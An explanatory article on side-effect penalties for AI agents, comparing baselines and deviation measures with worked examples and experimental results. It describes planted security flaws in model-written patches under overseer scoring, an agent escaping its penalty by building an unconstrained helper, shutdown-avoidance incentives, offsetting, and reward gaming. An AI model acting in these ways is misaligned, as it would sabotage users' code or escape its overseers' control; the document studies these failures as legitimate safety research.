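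Penalising gains also discourages useful ones. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its job. An impact penalty would discourage this.

### Choosing the price

Suppose the robot earns 10 for reaching C and the task's discount factor is 0.9. The shortcut returns 9 and the detour 7.29. Under the attainable utility measure from the table, the discounted deviations add up to 0.339 for the shortcut and 0.034 for the detour.

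| λ | Shortcut | Detour | Staying in A | Robot's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 0 | Shortcut |
| 10 | 5.6 | 6.9 | 0 | Detour |
| 250 | −75.8 | −1.2 | 0 | Staying in A |

The robot breaks the vase if λ is below about 5.6 and never leaves the depot if λ is above about 214. Any value in between gives the behaviour the engineers want.

This range disappears if the auxiliary goals use a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99. Every harmless move then changes the goals' values by about 0.09, so the total penalty for the detour's four moves is almost as large as the penalty for breaking the vase. The robot takes the shortcut for every λ up to about 23 and stays in A for any larger λ. Turner and colleagues also found that low discount factors made their agents less likely to move.

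In *Conservative Agency*, λ loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks the reward might be, but this interpretation doesn't give λ a value. Designers commonly start with a high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does its job. Lindner and colleagues object that the agent may go straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. This could happen because the steps are too large or because no good value exists, as in the second version of the grid. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that some harm appears only much later, so people may not notice that they have lowered λ too far.

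Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 for the penalty's weight and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. This is a fair way to compare penalties in an experiment, but engineers who had such a measure could train the agent on it directly.

No value of λ gives a statistical guarantee, because λ only scales a penalty that the agent will accept whenever the reward is high enough. If delivering the parcel earned a reward of 100, the robot would break the vase at any λ below about 56. The formula also contains no tolerance, error probability or sample size. A bound on the shortfall would need an extra assumption about how deviation relates to the true return.

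Some methods rank the objectives instead of setting a penalty weight. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that puts the task first, then reduces side effects as far as it can without losing more than a fixed amount of task performance. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks a version of AUP, based on the agent's beliefs about the state, above the task reward, so that no amount of reward can justify extra impact. But such a strict ranking works only if harmless actions have a deviation of exactly zero. With the measure in the table, even a step down to D has a deviation of 0.01, so the robot would stay in A.

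### Results in SafeLife

The first tests of AUP used grids with a few dozen states and a single possible side effect. SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), has billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells, and a careless move can set off changes that spread.

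In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned reward for keeping grey cells alive in marked areas in three "append" tasks, and for removing red cells in the "prune" task. The levels also contained green patterns that did not affect the reward. The side-effect score measured how far these patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically added about 4 to the score.

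The researchers used only one auxiliary goal, which they did not design by hand:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw.
2. A neural network learned to compress each observation into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward.
3. A second network spent a million steps learning how well the agent could pursue this reward from each state.
4. The agent trained on the task for 3.9 million steps with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

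The table compares the results with PPO trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Append, easy | 28% | Higher than PPO |
| Append, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Append, with more green cells | 63% | Lower than PPO |
| Prune | About 75% | About the same |

AUP reduced side effects in every task and lost reward in only one. The size of the reduction is less certain, because in a separate set of runs on the easy append task, the same settings left 52% of PPO's side effects instead of 28%. The researchers tested the agents on their training levels. When every episode used a new level, AUP's side-effect score was 3.93, compared with 5.04 for PPO, and the reward fell from 32.1 to 26.1. A version that summarized each observation in 16 numbers kept the reward at 32.0 with a similar side-effect score.

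The runs on the easy append task also show what happens as λ rises:

| Final λ | Side-effect score | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The first increase in λ halves the side effects with almost no loss in task performance. After that, the agent avoids damage mainly by doing less, and at λ = 5 it stops moving.

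Turner and colleagues had not expected a single auxiliary goal to work so well. They suggest that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder to achieve, so almost any one of them can be used to detect the damage. Their other results fit this explanation less well. With four auxiliary goals, the side-effect score rose to 3.77 and the reward fell to 9.6, and with eight the agent earned almost no reward. Replacing the learned summary with a random one also gave no improvement over PPO on the prune task, although it removed 48% of the side effects when cells appeared at random. The choice of goal therefore matters, and nobody has fully explained why this one worked.

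Agents trained with a cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from the start of the level, left fewer side effects than AUP agents on two of the tasks. But they consistently earned less reward, and usually none when cells appeared at random.

### Charging only for the final state

AUP requires extra networks to estimate how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, use only a distance between states. If D_t is the distance between the actual state and the baseline state at time t, the penalty for one step, as Naiff and Goel write it, is

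γD_{t+1} − D_t

Adding up the discounted penalties over T steps cancels every term except the first and last:

Σₜ γᵗ( γD_{t+1} − D_t ) = γᵀD_T − D₀

The first distance is zero if the agent starts in the baseline state, so the total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. Suppose the robot moves a chair a distance of 1 and then puts it back. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9 for the first action and −1 for the second. Discounting changes the second penalty to −0.9, so the total is zero.

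The discount weakens the penalty in long episodes. If a broken vase counts as a distance of 1 and λ = 10, the penalty for breaking it is 8.1 in a two-step episode but only 1.2 in a 20-step episode. The shortcut gains 1.71 over the detour, so the robot would break the vase in the longer episode. A discount factor close to 1 largely avoids this.

Griffin and colleagues also derived error bounds for the agent's best policy when the penalty is misspecified. In their gridworld experiments, the penalties prevented side effects while letting the agent finish its task.

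### Tests on language-model agents

Language models that use software tools often cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model made a change the user had not authorised, such as forwarding one of two similar emails without asking which the user meant. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%.

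Nobody appears to have trained a language-model agent with relative reachability or AUP as defined above. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that research on the side effects of such agents has mostly taken place at evaluation time. The closest test is by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They keep the form of the AUP penalty but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from other models, called overseers. The program considers several possible actions and picks the one with the highest value of

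U(a) − λ · Σᵢ | qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀) |

Here U is the agent's own rating of an action, qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious default action. The program adjusts λ after every action:

λ_new = λ + η(loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate of harm, and η controls the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.27 and a safe one lowers it by 0.03. These increases and decreases cancel out when one action in ten is harmful.

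This provides a guarantee that a fixed λ lacks. If λ_max is the price at which the program always picks the default, the average loss over n actions is at most

α + [ (λ_max − λ_start)/η + 1 ] / n

The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it is weak over short runs. With λ_max = 1, λ_start = 0, η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, it allows an average loss of 16% over 100 actions. It limits only recorded harm, so the agent's return can still fall well below a reference policy's.

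In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 software bugs, with high, medium and low effort. The low-effort patch was the default. Half the time, the researchers secretly instructed the model to put a security flaw in the high-effort patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the patches.

| Method | Patches with a planted flaw | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
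| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| α = 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method matched its targets closely, but accepting flaws in a tenth of all patches raised the share of bugs fixed by only 3.3 percentage points over the default. The trade-off was better in a text adventure with ethical choices. With α = 0.15, the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the average reward was 55.5, compared with 54.0 without a penalty.

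The method needs to know after each action whether that action did harm. The researchers knew where the flaws were because they had planted them, but a company might discover a real flaw months later or never. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes, since it controls a long-run rate.

On a grid where the number of animals in the agent's way changed with the seasons, the method with an adjustable λ did less harm than AUP with a fixed λ in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), when its agent moved around more. The comparison shows that the method adapts to risk, but its total harm over the two runs was slightly higher (116 against 107).

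Two other experiments penalised specific harms instead of deviation from a baseline state. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did favours for one another that could harm an absent team. A penalty reduced the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1% in situations designed to tempt the agents, but they also granted fewer favours overall, down from 77.5% to 70.5%. *RLVP* (2026) penalised agents for breaking rules, such as a requirement to read something before changing it. On one benchmark, harmful actions fell to about a sixth, although the small model in that test rarely solved the tasks with or without the penalty.

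### Do the auxiliary goals contain hidden values?

In the six-cell grid, AUP protects the vase only because one of the three goals involves it, even though an impact penalty is supposed to spare engineers from listing everything they care about. Without that goal, breaking the vase and stepping down to D both have a deviation of about 0.01, so no λ can make the robot prefer the detour.

Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem in a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the total mass of waste. The controller might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger mass of harmless oxygen. Raising λ never makes the controller switch to the oxygen reaction, and eventually makes it shut the plant down.

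One reply is to choose the goals at random. In one small grid in *Conservative Agency*, five random reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect. A random reward function will almost always give different values to states with and without an intact vase. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* likewise relies on diverse goals rather than particular ones. This reply works only if the agent's description of the world includes the vase, and somebody has to decide what to include.

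Naiff and Goel accept that a measure of impact has to reflect human values, but they think it needs less detail than a full reward function. People who disagree about whether an action is good may still agree that it has a large impact. If they disagree about the impact too, engineers can use the highest estimate. Their argument is plausible for disasters, but it would not help much in the chemical plant, where engineers need to know which kind of waste is harmful.

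A penalty based on random goals also misses harms that leave the agent's abilities unchanged. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* notes that AUP protects the agent's own options. An assistant that forwards a confidential email to the wrong person may still be able to do everything it could do before, even though the sender has been harmed. The Future of Life Institute (2018) published a similar caution that relative reachability can miss effects that people care about but that do not reduce future options.

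### Could the agent build a helper?

Naiff and Goel discuss Stuart Armstrong's argument that an agent could escape the penalty by building a second agent. AUP penalises gains in an agent's own abilities to discourage it from becoming more powerful. If the agent builds a powerful helper that it does not control, its own abilities may hardly change, so the penalty stays low while the helper pursues the task without restriction. Persuading a person to do the work could have the same effect.

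The loophole applies only to limits on gains. A helper does not restore abilities that the agent has lost, so relative reachability still penalises breaking the vase. But it doesn't discourage gains in power, and a sufficiently powerful agent could make large changes while keeping every state within reach.

Engineers could penalise the agent for building the helper, but Naiff and Goel report that the conditions for avoiding such a penalty are easy to meet, so this offers little protection. A stronger approach is to measure the state of the world instead of the agent's abilities. One proposal tracks billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and compares them with their predicted values in a world without the agent. A distance-impact penalty has the same advantage if its distance covers the right facts, because it then counts a change whether the agent or its helper caused it. However,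 engineers again have to choose which facts matter.

### Can many small effects add up?

Relative reachability penalizes further damage less as damage accumulates. Suppose a room has ten vases that can break separately. Ignoring discounting and the robot's position, breaking the first puts half of all combinations of broken and intact vases out of reach, the second another quarter, and the tenth about a thousandth. With λ = 10, the penalties for the first three are 5, 2.5 and 1.25. A robot that gains 1.71 from each shortcut would spare the first two vases, but if someone else had already broken those, it would break the third and all the rest.

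AUP avoids this if each vase has its own auxiliary goal. Breaking any of the ten then causes a deviation of about 0.1, however many are already broken, and any λ above about 17 protects them all. More generally, Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on human feedback.

Neither change limits the agent's total impact. If an action's reward slightly exceeds its penalty, the agent will repeat it as often as it can. SafeLife is a partial test of this problem, because its score counts all the damage to the green patterns at the end of an episode. AUP reduced that total in all four tasks, but between about a quarter and three quarters of the damage remained. A firm limit would require a budget for total impact, much like the budget for lost reward in conservative exploration.

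## Choosing what a side-effect penalty compares against

In the six-cell grid, only the robot moves, so every sensible baseline state contains an intact vase. In most real settings, people and machines also change things, so the penalty depends heavily on the baseline. A designer can compare the actual state with the starting state, the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start, or the state that would exist if it had done nothing at the latest step only. A fourth option is to use some other default policy in place of doing nothing.

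### The starting state

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld called Sushi to show what goes wrong when a penalty uses the starting state as its baseline. A dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt, and a hungry customer eats it if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not the agent knocks the sushi off the belt.

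Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. A penalty relative to the starting state counts this loss against the agent, although the customer caused it. Since both routes are equally long, even a tiny penalty gives the agent a reason to take the sushi away, a fault called interference.

Turner and colleagues observe that each baseline implies an assumption about how the environment came to suit people. The starting state is a suitable baseline if people have already arranged the environment as they want it, but not if some processes ought to continue, because even the movement of a clock's hands would add to the penalty.

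### Doing nothing since the start

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world with one in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. To make this precise, they imagine that the switch-on signal passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The baseline is the probability distribution over worlds in which the gas blocked the signal. People who found the AI still off would probably try again, which complicates the comparison.

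Later work usually replaces this event with an agent that takes the no-op at every step. This inaction baseline removes the problem in Sushi, because the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too. But it creates another problem, which Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off.

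In the baseline the vase is broken, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. Suppose the agent could reach the baseline state in three moves by putting the vase back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the unreachability measure gives a deviation of 1 − 0.99³, or about 0.03, at every step. If λ is 10 and 15 steps remain, the penalties add up to about 4.5. The agent can avoid most of this penalty and still keep the reward of 50 by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, which is called offsetting.

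### Doing nothing at the latest step

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. It keeps the agent's earlier actions and replaces only the latest one with a no-op. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt. At the next step, the baseline state already contains the rescued vase, so the agent receives no penalty for leaving it alone. The eaten sushi adds no penalty either, since the customer eats it whether or not the agent acts.

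This baseline suits environments where people keep adapting to what the agent has done. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it because it penalises each action only once and never penalises inaction.

### Testing baselines and deviation measures together

Krakovna and colleagues combined all three baselines with three deviation measures. They also varied whether the measures discounted distant states and whether the measures counted gains as well as losses. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. The third test, Box, checks whether the agent avoids getting a box permanently stuck in a corner.

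| Baseline | Deviation measure | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Starting state | Relative reachability | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting state | Attainable utility | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction since the start | Unreachability | Pass | Pass only if undiscounted | Fail |
| Inaction since the start | Relative reachability | Pass | Pass only if undiscounted and counting losses only | Pass |
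| Inaction since the start | Attainable utility | Pass | Mixed if counting losses only, otherwise fail | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Stepwise inaction prevents interference and offsetting, but unreachability fails in Box with any baseline because it penalises both possible pushes equally. Relative reachability and attainable utility depend on how much the agent has lost, so combining either with stepwise inaction avoids all three faults.

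The undiscounted version of relative reachability also passed every test with inaction since the start as the baseline. It measures only whether the agent can reach a state, however long that takes. The agent can still break a rescued vase, so the rescue adds no penalty for the agent to offset. However, this version does not penalize any reversible change.

The unreachability penalty passes the Sushi test with a starting-state baseline only because the moving belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does. The penalty is therefore constant, and DeepMind Safety Research says the agent arguably avoids interference for the wrong reason. The same summary reports that Turner and colleagues got similar results in separate experiments, except for the starting-state baseline in the off-switch test.

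An agent without a penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in Sushi and 0.98 in the vase test. These two tests therefore mainly detect faults that a penalty introduces, and only Box tests whether the penalty prevents damage.

### Delayed effects

Suppose an agent puts a vase on a belt that will drop it two steps later. Right after that, the vase is intact and the agent could still take it off the belt, so the measured deviation is small. By the time the vase breaks, it is on the belt in the stepwise baseline too, so the penalty misses the damage.

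Designers usually address this with inaction rollouts. A program predicts what would happen from both the actual state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing from now on, then compares the two futures. Krakovna and colleagues weight the comparison k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γᵏ. If a broken vase counts as a deviation of 1 at every step from when it breaks, and γ is 0.99, a vase that breaks after two steps adds 0.99², or 0.98, to the penalty, while one that breaks after 100 steps adds 0.37. Turner and colleagues compare the futures at a single later step, which is simpler but misses anything that happens after it.

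Rollouts can also exaggerate harm. Lindner and colleagues point out that if an agent jumps, it does nothing after take-off in the rollout, so it cannot prepare to land. They suggest using the agent's current policy in the rollout instead.

Even with rollouts, the agent may have no reason to prevent harm it has set in motion. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house.

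The following table shows the penalty if a broken vase has a deviation of 1 and λ is 5. It ignores discounting and all other changes.

| Baseline | Agent leaves the door open | Agent closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, counting losses only | 5 | 5 |
| Stepwise inaction, counting gains and losses | 5 | 10 |
| Inaction since the start | 5 for each step the vase is broken | 0 |

With stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts the damage. After that, a broken vase is the default outcome. Closing the door then avoids no penalty, and if the penalty also counts gains, closing it adds 5 to the penalty because it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken. With inaction since the start, the baseline still has a closed door and an intact vase, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

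### When should the agent undo its own actions?

Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt both undo an earlier action. But the agent opened the door only to reach the shop, whereas saving the vase was its task. Comparing against stepwise inaction gives the agent no incentive to undo either action, while comparing against inaction since the start encourages it to undo both. A designer who wants the agent to prevent delayed damage therefore has to find another way to stop it from undoing what the task achieved.

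In the future-task paper, Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing against inaction since the start, which reverses the conclusion of the relative reachability paper. They would rely on the task reward to protect the result. For example, the agent could earn 1 for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for rescuing it. In the earlier calculation, the penalty for an intact vase is 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 per step, so the agent would now keep it safe. They argue that a designer cannot list everything an agent should avoid, but should be able to describe what the task is meant to achieve.

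On this view, the vase test partly reflects a badly designed reward. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Victoria Krakovna recalled that agents in the first version of the test repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back to collect more reward. She stopped this by changing the layout so that the agent could not catch up with a vase it had put back.

Lindner and colleagues have three objections to relying on the task reward to prevent offsetting. A reward high enough to prevent it may also lead the agent to accept other side effects to keep the task completed. Some tasks have no final state that a designer could reward. And an agent that earns reward for as long as the result lasts has a reason to avoid being switched off.

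Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised the harder case of an agent that cures cancer. The cure's value lies in what happens after the agent has finished, as people recover and live longer. These effects all differ from what would happen without the agent, and nobody could list every good one in a reward function. Krakovna had no firm answer. The proposal seems adequate when the designer can describe the desired state, such as an intact vase, but not when most of the benefit comes later.

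A compromise is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent completes a task. The baseline then contains the rescued vase once the agent has earned its reward, but it still contains a closed door while the agent is on its way to the shop. This method needs a rollout at each restart, because otherwise it would not penalize damage that has been set in motion but has not yet happened. Krakovna calls this solution ad hoc. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, so that the agent preserves those and remains free to undo everything else. They leave open how to extend this to tasks without a clear goal state.

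### When doing nothing is dangerous

A no-op is a poor baseline for an agent driving a car on a winding road, because doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. As Krakovna and colleagues note in the relative reachability paper, a stepwise penalty would not discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car, since the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. A baseline of inaction since the start also fails if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

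The designer could instead use a default policy, such as following the road. But a default that suits one task may not suit another, and Lindner and colleagues consider how to choose one an open problem for any task that needs continuous control.

They also think the baseline should be a safe policy. The future-task paper instead treats the baseline as a description of what happens by default, good or bad. A bad default outcome is not a side effect, because the agent did not cause it.

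This disagreement matters less if "by default" means that nobody deployed the agent, because a person would then be driving the car instead of an idle agent. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish these cases by giving the world without the agent its own transition probabilities, separate from those for the agent's actions. They use this world as a baseline for performance rather than impact, and call an agent's performance detrimental if its expected return is lower than the return without any agent.

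### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The method in the future-task paper is based on the idea that side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. Breaking a vase matters, for example, because somebody may want to put flowers in it. The agent therefore earns an auxiliary reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach a particular state. A task that would take N steps from the current state has value γᴺ, and the auxiliary reward is proportional to the average value over all tasks.

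This reward alone causes interference. Suppose the agent can either keep the sushi on the belt or let a customer eat it. Nobody can restore eaten sushi, but the agent can let the customer eat it at any time, so keeping it on the belt leaves both states reachable. With γ = 0.99, the agent gets more reward by preventing the meal unless the designer makes the task of reaching the state with eaten sushi at least 100 times as likely as the task of reaching the state with sushi on the belt.

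Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by using a baseline policy as a filter. They run this policy from the start for as many steps as the agent has taken, then imagine a second agent that begins the future task from the resulting state. The real agent earns the reward for a task only once both would have completed it. If the second agent needs N′ steps, the task's value becomes

E[ γ^max(N, N′) ]

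For example, if the agent could reach a goal in three steps and the second agent in five, the task is worth 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. The agent earns nothing extra for being closer to the goal than the second agent. If the customer has eaten the sushi in the baseline, the second agent can never complete a task that needs it. That task is worth zero whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by taking the sushi away.

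When actions have deterministic outcomes, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability with a baseline of inaction since the start. Each task's value falls below its baseline value by max(γ^N′ − γ^N, 0), the quantity that relative reachability averages over states.

The paper defines an interference incentive as a case where some policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy when the task reward is set to zero. It proves that the filtered reward never creates such an incentive in a deterministic environment. Since max(N, N′) is at least N′, no task can be worth more than γ^N′. An agent that follows the baseline policy has N = N′ throughout and earns this amount, so no other policy can earn more.

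The theorem applies to an agent with no task. In the AXRP interview, Filan points out that it does not say how the auxiliary reward should rank the other policies, which matters once a task gives the agent a reason to depart from the baseline. Krakovna agrees that the definition is incomplete.

### Experiments with future tasks

The paper tests the method in Sushi, Box, a grid with a vase on the shortest path, and two puzzles where an agent collecting coins can get boxes stuck against walls. The table shows how many times per episode, on average, the agent interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect.

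| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no filter, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks, with filter, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks, no filter, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with filter, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

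The exact method with the filter avoided every fault, but it ran out of memory on the largest puzzle. The neural-network version removed about two thirds of the side effects on that puzzle. The filter made a difference only in Sushi, the one test where something changes without the agent causing it.

The researchers set the weight of the auxiliary reward as high as they could while the agent still earned the full task reward, or 90% of it with the neural network. This makes the experiment more realistic than the earlier one, in which they tuned the penalty on a performance measure hidden from the agent.

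### Environments with chance events

The proof does not cover random environments, and the method can fail in them. An appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives an example in which a person has a 10% chance of coming into a room and knocking over a vase. The agent should not stop the person when this happens, and it should not break the vase itself when it doesn't.

Suppose the program simulates the baseline separately from what really happens. For a task that needs the vase, the vase must be intact in both the simulated room and the real one. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the agent does nothing, but 0.9 if it keeps the person out, so the agent has an incentive to interfere.

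The appendix proposes using the same random seed for both versions, so the person enters either both or neither. The chance is then 0.9 whether or not the agent interferes, so the incentive disappears. But only a simulator has a random seed, and the paper gives no way to do this in the real world.

Armstrong and Levinstein favour comparing probabilities instead of particular outcomes. In their example, an AI serves an unpredictable voter apricots instead of biscuits, and this happens to decide a very close election. They do not want to count this as high impact, because many other small events could have done the same. Lindner and colleagues add that in chaotic environments, a comparison with one particular outcome penalises nearly every action, so the penalty either stops the agent from acting at all or is too weak to prevent real harm.

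However, comparing probabilities alone would miss some side effects. An agent could keep the person out of the room and break the vase itself one time in ten. The vase would be as likely to break as in the baseline, so the penalty would be zero, even though the agent had interfered with the person and sometimes broken the vase.

### What the designer needs to know

The baselines also differ in how much information they require:

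| Baseline | What the designer needs |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A record of the first state |
| Inaction since the start | A prediction of how the world would have developed without the agent, and the time since the start |
| Stepwise inaction | A safe no-op and a prediction of its immediate result, plus a longer prediction to catch delayed effects |
| Another default policy | A sensible action for every state, and a prediction of where those actions lead |

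Predicting the world without the agent gets harder over time. After the agent has run for a year, the designer would have to work out what that year would have been like without it. Krakovna also doubts that such a distant alternative is still a relevant comparison.

The relative reachability experiments used a perfect model of what happens when the agent does nothing. The future-task experiments used the agent's own experience of doing nothing, and assumed that nothing would change in states where it had not yet tried doing nothing. The results were similar to those with an exact model, although most of these grids don't change when the agent does nothing.

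Turner and colleagues' basic version of AUP also learns the value of a no-op from experience, so it needs no simulator. But it compares only one step ahead, which is why it failed to protect the off-switch. The agent must also try doing nothing to learn that value, which would be unsafe in a self-driving car, so the car's designer would need a simulator even for the one-step comparison.

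## What each method assumes about its baseline, compared on one task

Suppose the delivery robot can take a safe route, take a shortcut that breaks a vase, or stay in the depot. The owners would assign a loss of 5 to breaking the vase, but the stated reward omits this loss. The reference policy always takes the safe route. The last two columns subtract an impact penalty of λ times the deviation from the state that would result if the robot did nothing.

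| Choice | Stated return | Deviation | True return | Penalised, λ = 2 | Penalised, λ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 9 | −2.5 |
| Shortcut | 11 | 3 | 6 | 5 | −64 |
| Staying in the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shortcut passes a test on the stated return, since 11 is more than 10, but it lowers the true return by 4. A larger log would only make it more certain to pass. An exploration budget doesn't prevent this either, because every shortcut adds to the robot's surplus.

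The robot takes the safe route for any λ between 0.4 and 20, such as λ = 2. With λ = 25, it stays in the depot and falls 10 below the reference. The engineers can calculate this range from the stated returns and deviations, but they have a reason to choose a λ within it only if they know that the shortcut's harm exceeds 1.

Whether the idle robot has fallen short depends on the baseline. If nobody else would have delivered the parcel, the return without any agent is 0, so even the robot that breaks the vase is not detrimental by Marklund and colleagues' standard. To separate small losses from catastrophes, they also compare performance with the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a random arrangement of the world. The closer an agent's performance falls to that value, the more of people's past work the agent has undone.

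### Copying, capping and divergence penalties on the same task

If the reference never takes the shortcut, the robot won't take it under any of these three methods, so the vase is safe regardless of its value. Baseline bootstrapping copies the reference's probability of zero, a likelihood cap multiplies that zero by k, and any policy that uses the shortcut has infinite chi-squared divergence from the reference.

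Most reference policies are less regular. Suppose this one takes the safe route on 96% of trips, takes the shortcut on 2%, and stays in the depot on 2%. Its stated return is 9.82 and its true return is 9.72.

Baseline bootstrapping protects the vase only when the log contains little data about the shortcut. With a threshold of 20 visits, a log of 500 trips contains too few shortcuts (about ten), so the method copies the baseline's 2% probability of taking the shortcut. A log of 5,000 trips contains about 100, so the method no longer copies the baseline and always takes the shortcut, for a true shortfall of 3.72.

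A quantilizer that can at most double any of the reference's probabilities (k = 2) takes the shortcut on 4% of trips and never stays in the depot. Its true return is 9.84, slightly above the reference's. With k = 10, it takes the shortcut on 20% of trips and its true return is 0.52 below the reference's. The break-even point is k = 3.5, but the engineers would have to know that the reference causes 0.1 of unlisted harm per trip to find it.

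Using a divergence penalty requires knowing the correlation between the stated and true returns, which is 0.89 here. Liu and colleagues' bound then allows a loss of 3.72 for always taking the shortcut, which is exactly what the robot would lose. The policy with the best guarantee takes the shortcut on 2.2% of trips, never stays in the depot and gains 0.19. But the correlation is high only because both returns are zero on idle trips. Without those trips, the correlation would be −1 and the bound would not apply.

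A KL penalty has no comparable link to the true return. The robot would take the shortcut on about 5% of trips if the penalty's weight were 1, and on 99.8% if it were 0.1.

### When an impact penalty bounds the shortfall

We can also derive a bound on the true shortfall from an impact penalty, using our own argument, which has three premises. Let J be a policy's stated performance, D its expected total deviation, and H its expected omitted harm, so that its true performance is T = J − H.

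1. The agent exactly maximises J − λD, and the reference is one of the policies it could have chosen.
2. The omitted harm is never negative and is at most c times the deviation, so 0 ≤ H ≤ cD.
3. The penalty's weight λ is at least c.

Then, for the agent's policy π,

T(π) = J(π) − H(π)

≥ J(π) − λD(π)

≥ J(π_ref) − λD(π_ref)

≥ T(π_ref) − λD(π_ref)

The first inequality holds because the harm is at most cD, and so at most λD. The second holds because the agent preferred π to the reference. The third holds because the reference's true performance can't exceed its stated performance. The agent therefore performs at most λD(π_ref) worse than the reference.

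In the example with a reference that always takes the safe route, the shortcut does 5 units of harm with a deviation of 3, so c is about 1.67. For λ = 2, the bound is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the actual shortfall is zero. For λ = 25, the bound is 12.5, and the actual shortfall is 10. For λ = 0.3, the robot takes the shortcut and falls 4 short, although the formula gives 0.15. The argument doesn't cover this case because 0.3 is less than c.

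The bound is tightest, at 0.83, when λ equals c. If the reference policy is to do nothing, its deviation and the bound are both zero, so the agent never does worse than an idle one.

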